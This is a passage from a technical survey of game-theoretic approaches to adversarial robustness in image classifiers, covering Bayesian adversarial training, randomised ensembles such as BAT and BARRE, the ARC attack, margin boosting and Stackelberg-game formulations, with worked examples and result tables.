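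The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues attacked the average loss, which is the weaker of the two attacks in the example with alterations A and B. They found that up to 1,000 PGD steps made little difference, but extra steps don't help an attack that maximizes the wrong quantity. The CIFAR-10 baseline is also weak. Ehrenberg and colleagues gave a ResNet18 standard adversarial training, and it almost exactly matched Adv-BNN's figures, at a slightly smaller budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues used a VGG network, so the match doesn't show that the Bayesian part is useless. A stronger attack on two networks of the same design, one Bayesian and one not, would show how much the Bayesian part helps.

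Feng and colleagues object, more basically, that this kind of training departs from Bayesian inference. In ordinary variational training, the objective equals the log-probability of the training labels, which is fixed, minus the divergence between q and the true posterior, so raising the objective brings q closer to the posterior. In Adv-BNN, the damage done by the attack is also subtracted, and training can reduce that damage while moving q away from the posterior. The resulting ensemble may be good and robust, but the spread of its predictions no longer has a clear meaning as uncertainty.

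### Bayesian Adversarial Learning and the missing joint distribution

Ye and Zhu (2018) let both players make random choices in a method called Bayesian Adversarial Learning. The learner draws weights w that fit the current altered data set D̃, and the attacker then draws a new altered data set that raises the loss L of those weights. Arce and colleagues write the two rules as

$$p(w\mid\tilde D)\propto e^{-L(\tilde D;w)}\,p(w)$$

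$$p(\tilde D\mid w,D)\propto e^{\,L(\tilde D;w)-\kappa\,\text{cost}(\tilde D,D)}$$

Each player is more likely to choose better moves but does not always choose the best one. The parameter κ sets the penalty on the attacker for moving away from the clean data D. When κ is very large, the attacker changes almost nothing, so the learner in effect trains on clean data. κ therefore has the same role as the perturbation budget in other formulations, and it affects the trade-off only through the strength of the attack.

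Alternating draws like these are called Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution of two unknowns. The method requires both rules to come from the same joint distribution, and in 2025 Arce and colleagues proved that these two rules do not.

An invented example shows the problem. Network A does well on altered data set 1 and badly on data set 2, and network B does the opposite. The learner picks the network that suits the current data 80% of the time. The attacker picks the data that hurts the current network 80% of the time. In the long run, each network and each data set turns up half the time, but how often they turn up together depends on whose move came last:

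| Pair | After the learner's move | After the attacker's move |
|---|---|---|
| A with data set 1 | 40% | 10% |
| A with data set 2 | 10% | 40% |
| B with data set 1 | 10% | 40% |
| B with data set 2 | 40% | 10% |

If both rules came from one joint distribution, the two columns would be the same. They differ because the learner's rule makes well-matched pairs common, while the attacker's rule makes them rare.

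The general proof follows the same reasoning. If a joint distribution exists, the learner's rule forces it to have the form

$$p(w,\tilde D\mid D)=e^{-L(\tilde D;w)}\,p(w)\,g(\tilde D,D)$$

where g does not depend on w. For fixed weights, the attacker's rule must then be proportional to e^(−L)·g. But the attacker's rule contains e^(+L), so g would have to be proportional to

$$e^{\,2L(\tilde D;w)-\kappa\,\text{cost}(\tilde D,D)}$$

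This depends on w through the loss, which contradicts the form of the joint distribution. The contradiction could be avoided only if the loss split into one part that depends only on the weights and another that depends only on the data. Then the same weights would be best for every data set, so the model could learn nothing from the data.

The sampled weights therefore don't come from a posterior, so a developer can't read their spread as uncertainty about the right network. Arce and colleagues stress that their criticism is formal and doesn't concern how well the method works in practice. Alternating between the two players might still produce a robust network, as standard adversarial training does without being Bayesian.

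Their own framework avoids the contradiction by making the attacker part of a single probability model, the random channel, instead of a second player with a rule of its own. With a variational q, the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Big[\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big]\Big]-\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

This is close to the Adv-BNN objective, except that it averages over the alterations the channel produces where Adv-BNN takes the worst one.

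Arce and colleagues also tested whether their defences protect the network's uncertainty estimates, which Feng and colleagues had asked for. They mixed MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST pictures, attacked both, and discarded the half the network was least certain about. Training on a mixture of attacks, or on a learned attack with half the pictures left clean, gave the highest accuracy on the remaining pictures at every attack strength.

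### A game against random noise

Hong and Kuruoglu (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, also describe a minimax game, but the opponent is a noisy copy of the network. The first player is an ordinary network f with fixed weights. The second is g = f + r·ξ, where ξ is random noise added to the weights and r is its size. They picture the possible networks as a sphere, with f at the centre and g on the surface, at a distance set by r.

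Both networks turn each picture into a list of numbers, and a separate method then gives the picture the label of its nearest neighbours. The payoff is the sum of three terms. The first two, one for f and one for g, are higher when the lists for different classes are easier to tell apart, and the third compares the two networks' outputs. The first player adjusts f to raise the payoff. For a given draw of noise, the second player searches for the r that lowers it most.

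The game has to limit how far g may differ from f, because the noise would overwhelm the network if r could grow freely. Hong and Kuruoglu explain this limit with a simpler version of the game, in which f and g must disagree on a fixed number c of predictions. If c is 100 out of 1,000, the noise may change 10% of the labels. In the version they tested, the third term of the payoff controls the difference between f and g, and replacing that term with log(1 + term) allows only a smaller difference. On MNIST, the search settled on an r of about 0.2 to 0.5 with the logarithm, compared with roughly 3 to 6 without it.

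In four runs on MNIST, f was between 96.3% and 96.7% accurate. An earlier closed-loop method, which plays a similar game between two networks without random noise, reached 97.69%. Hong and Kuruoglu attribute the difference to the extra noise in training. They then took one of the trained networks and added noise of different sizes to its weights:

| Noise size r | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
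|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.97% | 96.93% | 97.01% |
| 1 | 96.81% | 96.65% | 96.95% |
| 2 | 95.82% | 95.18% | 96.38% |
| 3 | 84.78% | 78.3% | 92.21% |
| 4 | 40.83% | 26.33% | 62.99% |
| 10 | 10.29% | 7.91% | 11.93% |

The network tolerates noise up to a size of about 2, but its accuracy then falls quickly and is no better than chance at 10. Hong and Kuruoglu suggest that developers of Bayesian networks could use the best-performing r as a guide to how much the weights should vary. But the permitted gap determines the spread of the weights in this game, which doesn't use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior.

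The experiments don't measure robust accuracy, because they contain no adversarial attacks. The second player chooses only the size of the noise, and its direction is random. An attacker who uses gradients also chooses the direction, which makes a large difference. In Feng and colleagues' rejection test on MNIST, a variational network scored 99.98% when half of the digits had random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attacker's budget, and 35.28% when PGD had altered half of them instead.

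## Randomised classifiers and mixed equilibria

Two classifiers label numbers as positive or negative. The left classifier labels numbers below −½ as positive, and the right classifier labels numbers above ½ as positive. An attacker may move any number by up to 1. The number 0 belongs to the negative class, and both classifiers label it correctly. Moving it to −1 causes an error only in the left classifier, and moving it to 1 causes an error only in the right one. The attack can therefore always succeed if the defender uses only one classifier, but it succeeds only half the time if the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them after the attacker has moved the number.

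A single randomly drawn classifier decides the label, as in MTDeep but unlike in a Bayesian neural network, so the attacker needs one alteration that works against whichever classifier is drawn. The robust accuracy of such a randomised classifier is its expected accuracy against an attacker who knows the probabilities of the draw but not its outcome.

The example comes from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021). In the full version, half of the inputs are 0 and belong to the negative class. The rest belong to the positive class and are split evenly between −1 and 1.

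| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 75% | 0% |
| Right only | 75% | 0% |
| Fair coin between them | 75% | 25% |
| Always "negative" | 50% | 50% |

The coin toss helps only with the 0s, because the attacker can move every positive number to 0, where both classifiers output "negative". The last row shows that a mix can be more robust than both of its members and still less robust than some other fixed classifier.

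As in the earlier example with two networks, the attacker has to randomise too. If the defender can choose only between these two classifiers, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which the defender tosses a fair coin to pick one and the attacker tosses another to decide whether to move each 0 to −1 or to 1.

### Why a fixed classifier is rarely in equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a game in which neither player randomises. There are two labels, both of which can occur anywhere in the input space, and the attacker may move each input by up to ε. The attacker's payoff is

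$$\text{error rate under attack}-\lambda\cdot\text{share of inputs moved}$$

where λ is a cost between 0 and 1. They also consider a cost that depends on the average distance moved. Without any cost, a pure equilibrium can exist for an uninteresting reason. The attacker pushes every input towards the decision boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the best place for the boundary stays where it was. The pure equilibrium in Balcan and colleagues' linear game also needs an attacker who makes such moves.

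Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists when the attacker is penalised for moving inputs. Consider the strip of inputs that the classifier labels positive and that lie within ε of the boundary. The attacker's best response moves all the positive inputs in the strip across the boundary and leaves the negative ones alone, because the classifier already gets those wrong. Only negative inputs remain in the strip, so the defender would do better to label it negative. The original classifier is therefore not a best response to the attack it provokes. The argument needs a boundary with inputs near it, so it doesn't apply when one label is more probable everywhere, because the best classifier then always gives that label and has no boundary.

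For adversarial training, this means that the optimal attack changes each time the network adapts to the previous one. Some fixed classifiers are still better than others. A defender who has to commit first can choose the one with the highest robust accuracy, but would want to change it after seeing the attack.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture can outperform any fixed classifier h₁ against this attacker. The defender uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α. If α is greater than 1 − λ, the penalty for this attack exceeds its expected gain, so the attacker doesn't make it. Attacks on h₁ may still be worthwhile, but they now fail some of the time because the defender sometimes uses h₂. The proof also requires α to be greater than λ, because h₂ mislabels some inputs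 even without an attack.

This guarantee depends heavily on λ, the penalty for attacking. If λ is 0.1, h₁ has to handle more than 90% of inputs, so h₂ can help only a little. If attacks carry no penalty, as in the usual definition of robust accuracy, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Equilibria when both players randomise

Meunier and colleagues drop the cost and let the attacker spread each input over several altered versions. They prove that the game has no duality gap, meaning that the value is the same whichever player commits first:

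$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

Here μ is the defender's probability distribution over classifiers θ, and Q is a distribution of altered inputs that the attacker can produce within the budget. The expectation is over both. The symbol inf means the lowest value the defender can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

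The payoff is an average over both players' random choices, so it is linear in each player's probabilities. Meunier and colleagues show that the attacker's possible distributions form a convex, compact set. The proof then uses a minimax theorem to show that the value is the same whichever player moves first, provided the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous (roughly, it may jump up at a point but not down). The error count meets these conditions for networks with continuous outputs if ties count as errors.

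The game therefore always has approximate equilibria, in which the defender comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers.

Meunier and colleagues also show when randomising does not help. An attacker who knows the defender's probabilities gains nothing by randomising, since one alteration per input is enough. On clean inputs, the best fixed classifier does as well as any mix. If the two classes lie far enough apart, some fixed classifier is also optimal under attack. Photographs may meet that condition, if the argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* is right.

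A proof that a mixed equilibrium exists does not provide the networks to mix. Meunier and colleagues trained mixes of up to four ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, attacking the current mix at each step and updating the networks' probabilities. The mixes' robust accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network, with no extra loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and they considered that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

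Their training method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose FRAT, a method with a partial guarantee. FRAT adjusts each network's parameters to reduce its loss and shifts probability towards the networks with lower losses. The attacker samples altered images using a noisy version of PGD. The paper proves that an idealised version of FRAT, in which both players move continuously instead of in steps, converges to a mixed equilibrium.

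### A game where smoothing and a one-step attack are optimal

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, fix the classifier and let both players alter its input. The attacker adds a vector a(x) to the input x and the defender adds a vector d, each with ℓ2 norm at most ε. The defender doesn't know x, so neither d nor the probability distribution it may be drawn from can depend on x. The attacker wins if the classifier labels x + a(x) + d differently from x.

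They assume that the decision boundary is flat near the data, so that a linear approximation f is accurate within 2ε of each input. The fast gradient method is then a best response to every defence:

$$a(x)=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

This attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary. When the score is linear, this lowers the score as much as the attacker's budget allows, whichever vector the defender adds. The defender's best response is to find the vectors d that protect the largest share of inputs from this attack and to draw one of them at random. Pal and Vidal call this randomised smoothing, although the usual method of that name adds Gaussian noise and averages the predictions.

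The attack and the defence form a Nash equilibrium. But the defender could equally well add the same optimal vector every time, so the defence doesn't depend on randomness.

The payoff also leaves out clean accuracy. In a hypothetical example, the boundary is at 0, ε is 1, 70% of inputs are at −0.5 and 30% are at 0.5. With no defence, clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is 0%. A defender who subtracts 1 from every input protects all the negative inputs but mislabels all the positive ones, attacked or not. Both accuracies become 70%, and the equilibrium does not account for the 30-point drop in clean accuracy.

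Pal and Vidal tested the defence on pairs of MNIST digits. The one-step attack reduced their approximate measure of accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%.

### What mixing does to the trade-off

Suppose the defender uses classifier i with probability αᵢ. On clean inputs, the mix's accuracy is simply the average of its members' accuracies, weighted by αᵢ. Under attack, it is at least the average, because for every input x with label y

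$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf 1[f_i(x+\delta)\ne y]\;\le\;\sum_i\alpha_i\,\max_{\delta}\mathbf 1[f_i(x+\delta)\ne y]$$

The symbol **1** equals one if the classifier is wrong and zero if it is right. On the right-hand side, the attacker picks a separate alteration for each classifier. On the left, the attacker must use the same alteration against all of them, so it can't do better than on the right.

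On a plot of clean against robust accuracy, mixtures of two models therefore lie on or above the straight line joining the two models. This result holds against an attacker who picks the best perturbation for each image, unlike the results in the MTDeep section, which come from finite matrices of attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out the exact robust error for two classifiers. Call an input split if the attacker can fool either classifier on it but no single alteration fools both, like the 0 in the opening example. If s is the share of split inputs, r₁ and r₂ are the two robust accuracies, and α is the probability of using the first classifier, their expression gives

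$$\text{robust accuracy}=\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2+s\cdot\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

The first two terms give the straight line, and the last term is the gain from split inputs. In the deployment example, the ordinary model has 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust model has 85% clean and 55% robust accuracy. Since the attacker can fool the robust model on 45% of inputs, s can be anything from 0% to 45%.

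| Use of ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, s = 0% | s = 20% | s = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 85% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 25% of the time | 87.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 75% of the time | 92.5% | 13.8% | 18.8% | 25% |
| Always | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who requires 90% clean accuracy can get at least 27.5% robust accuracy without training anything new. The mixing probability replaces a trade-off weight, and the developer can change it at any time, whereas changing β in TRADES requires retraining.

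A developer who maximises expected accuracy at a known attack share q gains nothing by choosing a mixture on the straight line, because one of the line's two ends always does at least as well. Mixing helps this developer only when there are split inputs. If s is 20%, the fair coin is the best choice when q is between about 12% and 22%. At q = 15%, its expected accuracy is 82.1%, compared with 80.8% for the ordinary model and 80.5% for the robust one.

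All this assumes that the attacker gets one try per input. If the attacker can submit the same altered picture three times, a classifier that chooses its model by a fair coin flip each time will misclassify the picture at least once on 87.5% of split inputs.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). The defender trains a first network with standard adversarial training, attacks it on every training picture, and trains a second network in the ordinary way on the altered pictures. For each new input, the defender picks one of the two networks at random. The figures below use probabilities chosen by a search, 80% for the first network and 20% for the second.

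| Data set | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | BAT | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | BAT | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The perturbation budget was 8/255. Gaining 13 points of robust accuracy while losing three points of clean accuracy would be an excellent trade-off. Because randomness can confuse an attack, PGD followed the gradient of the exact expected loss over the two networks for 100 steps.

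The robust accuracy of 0.55 is doubtful because an attacker can ignore the second network and target only the first, which is used for 80% of the draws. If BAT's first network is as robust as the single network in the table, this attack fools it on 58% of images. The mix is then wrong at least 46% of the time (0.8 × 0.58), so its robust accuracy can't be more than about 0.54.

### A stronger attack reverses the result

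Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain what went wrong by proving that, for linear classifiers, PGD on the expected loss behaves like PGD on a blend of the ensemble's members. The blend is not itself a member, so a perturbation designed to fool it may fool none of the classifiers in the ensemble.

In an invented example, an input has two features, both 0, and an attacker may move it a distance of up to 1. Classifier A's score is 0.9 minus the first feature, and classifier B's is 0.9 minus the second. A positive score gives the correct label. The defender tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, and the loss is cross-entropy.

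| Alteration | Score of A | Score of B | Average loss | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0% |
| Raise the first feature by 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 50% |
| Raise both features by 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0% |

PGD selects the diagonal move because it has the highest average loss, but that move fools none of the classifiers. Searching harder doesn't help, because the search still maximises average loss rather than misclassification. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on a BAT ensemble, adding ten random restarts to PGD raised the measured robust accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%, although restarts normally make an attack stronger.

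Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works on labels instead of the average loss. It goes through the networks from most to least probable, estimates each one's nearest decision boundary, and adjusts the current alteration so that it should cross that boundary. It keeps the adjustment only if the mix's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For deep networks, it repeats this in small steps. They prove that for linear classifiers with two labels, if every classifier in the mix labels the clean input correctly, ARC always finds a damaging alteration when one exists. PGD has no such guarantee, as the example shows.

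They trained BAT ensembles of two networks and measured both attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT, adaptive PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The apparent gain of 10 to 15 points becomes a loss of three to five. The same reversal occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities under ARC, the best choice was always to use the first network alone, which suggests that the loss is not just a result of the table using different attacks for the single network and the ensemble.

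The old robust accuracy figures cannot have been correct. In these ensembles, the first network was the one in the table's first column, and it handled about 90% of draws. For ResNet-20, PGD on that network alone makes the mixture wrong at least 49% of the time, so the mixture's true robust accuracy was at most 51%, not 61%.

Other randomised ensembles did even worse, including those of DVERGE networks, which seem ideal for mixing because they are trained to have different weaknesses. A random draw among three of these networks had 43.36% robust accuracy under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

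### When mixing does improve robustness

The exact formula for two classifiers implies that choosing between them with a fair coin is more robust than using either alone if and only if the share of split inputs is larger than the difference between their robust accuracies. Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that no uneven mix of two networks can be the only optimum. A search that settles on 90% and 10%, as the one for BAT did, is therefore a warning that the attack is too weak.

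BAT fails the test because an attacker can fool its second network on nearly every picture. The ResNet-18 in the table has 51.73% robust accuracy. Mixing it with a network at 0% would help only if more than 51.73% of pictures were split. At most 48.27% can be, because the attacker can't fool the ResNet-18 on the other 51.73%.

For M classifiers with robust errors η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the mix's robust error η satisfies

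$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta\;\le\;\eta_M$$

and that no tighter limits follow from the individual errors alone. Four networks that each fail on 50% of attacked pictures could at best form a mix that fails on 12.5%. This would require that every alteration fool only one of the four. At worst, the mix fails on 50%. A deterministic ensemble that averages its networks' outputs lacks this safeguard and can be less robust than its worst member.

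Their training method, BARRE, tries to keep every member robust while increasing the number of split inputs. It begins with one adversarially trained network. Each new network starts as a copy of the last and trains on attacks against the whole mix, including itself. The program regularly recalculates the best probabilities. These are the results for ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, all under ARC:

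| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.96% / 48.72% | 53.85% / 24.15% |
| Random draw from four trained independently | 80.99% / 51.43% | 54.30% / 26.73% |
| Random draw from four trained with BARRE | 83.54% / 52.13% | 54.63% / 26.93% |

Drawing at random from four independently trained networks gains almost three points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. This is the best evidence here that randomising itself helps, because the networks differ only in their random starting values. Randomising can't explain BARRE's extra clean accuracy, because a mix is only as accurate on clean images as its members are on average. The later networks must therefore be more accurate than the first, perhaps because each continues training from a copy of an earlier one.

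The gains are far below the theoretical limit, which is about 87% robust accuracy for four networks like the single one. With only two networks, BARRE reached 50.51% on CIFAR-10. If both were as robust as the single network, only about 4% of inputs were split. Dbouk and Shanbhag say it is very difficult in practice to get a large share of split inputs, because attacks on one network often fool another, but they still see much room for improvement.

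### Margin boosting

An ensemble can also take a majority vote instead of drawing one classifier at random. If an attacker can fool any one of three classifiers but never two at once, the vote is always right, while a random draw is right two thirds of the time. If the attacker can fool two at once, the vote is always wrong, while a random draw is still right a third of the time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, choose the votes through a zero-sum game. The defender assigns a weight to each possible classifier, written Q, and the attacker picks a training picture, a wrong label y′ and an alteration δ. The defender's payoff is the margin, which is the weighted share of votes for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one:

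$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{(x,y),\;y'\ne y,\;\delta}\;\big[h_Q(x+\delta)\big]_y-\big[h_Q(x+\delta)\big]_{y'}$$

If the solution is positive, the correct label wins every vote, so the ensemble has 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures. The game has no trade-off weight because a clean picture is one of the attacker's options.

They prove that the game has a positive solution exactly when the defender has a good reply to every mixed strategy of the attacker. With two labels, this means that for any weighting of the altered pictures, some single classifier is right slightly more than half the time. The order of moves can again be exchanged, so if the defender can always answer a known mix of attacks, some fixed set of voting weights works against every attack. They also prove that no other boosting method can guarantee perfect robust accuracy under a weaker condition.

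The MRBoost algorithm builds the ensemble one network at a time. The simulated attacker gives more weight to alterations that defeat the networks chosen so far, and the defender adds the network that does best against the weighted alterations. Every network in the final ensemble has an equal vote, so the game affects only which networks are chosen. For deep networks, MRBoost replaces the full weighting of alterations with a PGD search, also trains each network against attacks on itself, and uses a loss that also lowers the scores of wrong labels.

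On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results were as follows:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First MRBoost network (ResNet-18) | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152 of similar total size | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| RobBoost, an earlier boosting method, five networks | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| MRBoost, five networks | 86.16% | 54.42% |

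Going from one network to five raised clean accuracy by almost five points and robust accuracy by 2.5. Larger models trained in one go did not match this, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. These tests used PGD, and stronger attacks would probably lower the robust figures. Using the new loss in TRADES with a single WideResNet-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.76% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 52.40%.

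Voting takes more computation than a random draw because every network has to process every image. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison under ARC, a vote among four MRBoost networks had 85.07% clean and 52.15% robust accuracy. BARRE, which draws one network at random for each image, had the same robust accuracy and 1.5 points lower clean accuracy, with a quarter of the computation per image.

### Random noise as a mixed strategy

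A defender can also add random noise to the input or to the network, rather than choosing among a few networks. Pinot and colleagues point out that such a noisy network is a mixture of infinitely many classifiers, so the averaging argument applies to it too. But its clean accuracy is also an average over the noisy versions, many of which may be poor classifiers.

Recent work treats the accuracy lost to randomisation as a serious limit. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) notes that too much noise lowers clean accuracy and that attackers can recover usable gradients by averaging over the randomness. It proposes a defence that uses random hardware faults only during training, so the finished network is deterministic. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds a similar problem with smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over random noise to remove isolated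 pockets of vulnerability. For anything more complex than a linear classifier, enough smoothing to remove the pockets also introduces a lot of error. The paper instead uses a form of adversarial training with provable security.

An attack that averages over the noise may also be too weak a test of robustness. PGD on the expected loss averaged over BAT's two networks without sampling error, yet it overstated BAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 to 20 points.

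## Leader–follower games in which attacker and defender want different things

Randomising helps only a defender who can run several networks and keep secret which one is picked each time. Most developers deploy one fixed network, which makes them leaders in a Stackelberg game. They should therefore judge each candidate network by how well it performs after an attacker has studied it and responded. The defender in MTDeep is also the leader, but commits only to the probability of picking each network.

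A leader–follower game doesn't have to be zero-sum. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of model to Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who in 2011 let the learner lead and gave the attacker a separate payoff. Brückner and Scheffer argued that zero-sum models are often too pessimistic. A phisher, for example, wants to make money, which is not the exact opposite of what an email filter's operator wants. Their model also included a penalty for the attacker that grew with the square of the distance it moved the data. With a convex loss, this penalty gave the attacker exactly one best response, which made the game solvable.

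The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so it is less obvious that a defender who uses one and moves first has a best choice.

### Does a best network exist?

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the defender chooses the parameters of a network with a fixed architecture, each within a large but finite range. The network's output changes continuously with its parameters and input, so some alteration within the attacker's budget maximizes the loss on each input, and some choice of parameters minimizes the average of these maximum losses. Those parameters and the attack on them form the equilibrium. The equilibrium network also exactly solves the standard adversarial training problem.

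This is compatible with the proof by Pinot and colleagues that their game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because a leader can't switch networks after seeing the attack. Gao and colleagues prove that, on a finite data set, the defender's loss is at least as high when the defender leads with a single network as when both players randomise and move at the same time. When the attacker leads, the loss is no higher than in either case. Their proof guarantees that a best network exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

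### Robust accuracy and the margin loss

The equilibrium network has the lowest average loss under attack, which isn't the same as the highest robust accuracy. Gao and colleagues claim that the two coincide if both players use the margin loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(x,y)=\max_{j\ne y} f_j(x)-f_y(x)$$

Here f_j is the network's score for label j. The loss is negative if the correct label has the highest score and positive if a wrong label does. An attacker who maximises the loss will therefore find a misclassification whenever the budget allows one.

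That part of the argument is sound. But Gao and colleagues also need the network with the lowest average margin loss under attack to make the fewest errors under attack, and this doesn't follow. Suppose the defender has only two networks to choose from and the data consists of two pictures:

| Network | Margin loss under attack, picture 1 | Margin loss under attack, picture 2 | Average | Robust accuracy |
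|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +1 | −4.5 | 50% |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 100% |

Network A wins the game because its very safe classification of the first picture outweighs its error on the second. The claim about robust accuracy may still hold for particular architectures and data, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

### Robust accuracy first, clean accuracy second

Gao and colleagues propose to settle the trade-off in two stages. The defender first finds all the networks that do best under attack, and then picks the one among them with the lowest loss on clean inputs:

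$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta^*}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad \Theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

This has no trade-off weight. Robustness has absolute priority, and clean performance only breaks ties.

Ties are rare with the margin loss, so the second stage usually has no alternatives to choose from. Gao and colleagues therefore also consider a game whose payoff is robust accuracy. An attacker either can or cannot fool the network on a given picture, and a small enough change to the parameters generally won't alter that. On a finite training set, a whole region of parameter settings therefore has the same robust accuracy. They conclude that there is room to improve clean accuracy within this region, but clean accuracy also stays constant under small enough changes. The proof guarantees room to lower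 the clean loss, while evidence of any gain in clean accuracy has to come from experiments.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, two small convolutional networks and a perturbation budget of 8/255. After adversarial training with the margin loss, both networks were retrained on clean images with the ordinary loss and a limit on how far the parameters could move.

| Largest change in parameters | Network 1, clean / robust | Network 2, clean / robust |
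|---|---|---|
| None | 45.72% / 29.02% | 72.16% / 40.08% |
| 1% | 46.76% / 29.00% | 75.28% / 40.08% |
| 2% | 46.81% / 28.98% | 75.34% / 40.04% |
| 3% | 46.83% / 28.96% | 75.41% / 40.06% |

Network 2 gained more than three points of clean accuracy and lost almost no robust accuracy, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first 1%. The result calls for some caution because the figures come from 50,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so they probably describe pictures the networks had already trained on. There is also no sign that the starting networks had the highest robust accuracy their architectures allow. If adversarial training had stopped short of the optimum, the gain may simply reflect room to improve that the starting networks still had.

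Gao and colleagues also analyse the more usual approach of adding λ times the clean loss to the loss under attack, much as TRADES adds its two terms. They prove that a network trained this way has a clean loss no higher, and a loss under attack no lower, than one trained only against the attack. Unlike the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, this result holds for any data set. But it would hold for a weighted sum of any two objectives, and since both differences may be zero, it does not show that the two losses conflict.

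### An attacker who maximises the wrong loss

In most adversarial training, the attacker and the defender both use cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake for the attacker. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for the number of errors and, suitably scaled, an upper bound on it. The defender can limit errors by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise it without causing more errors.

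They show this with a linear classifier that gives three labels the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The correct label for the input (0, −1) is the first, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.8 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Alteration | Scores | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1 | First (correct) |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.2 | First (correct) |
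| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 | Third (wrong) |

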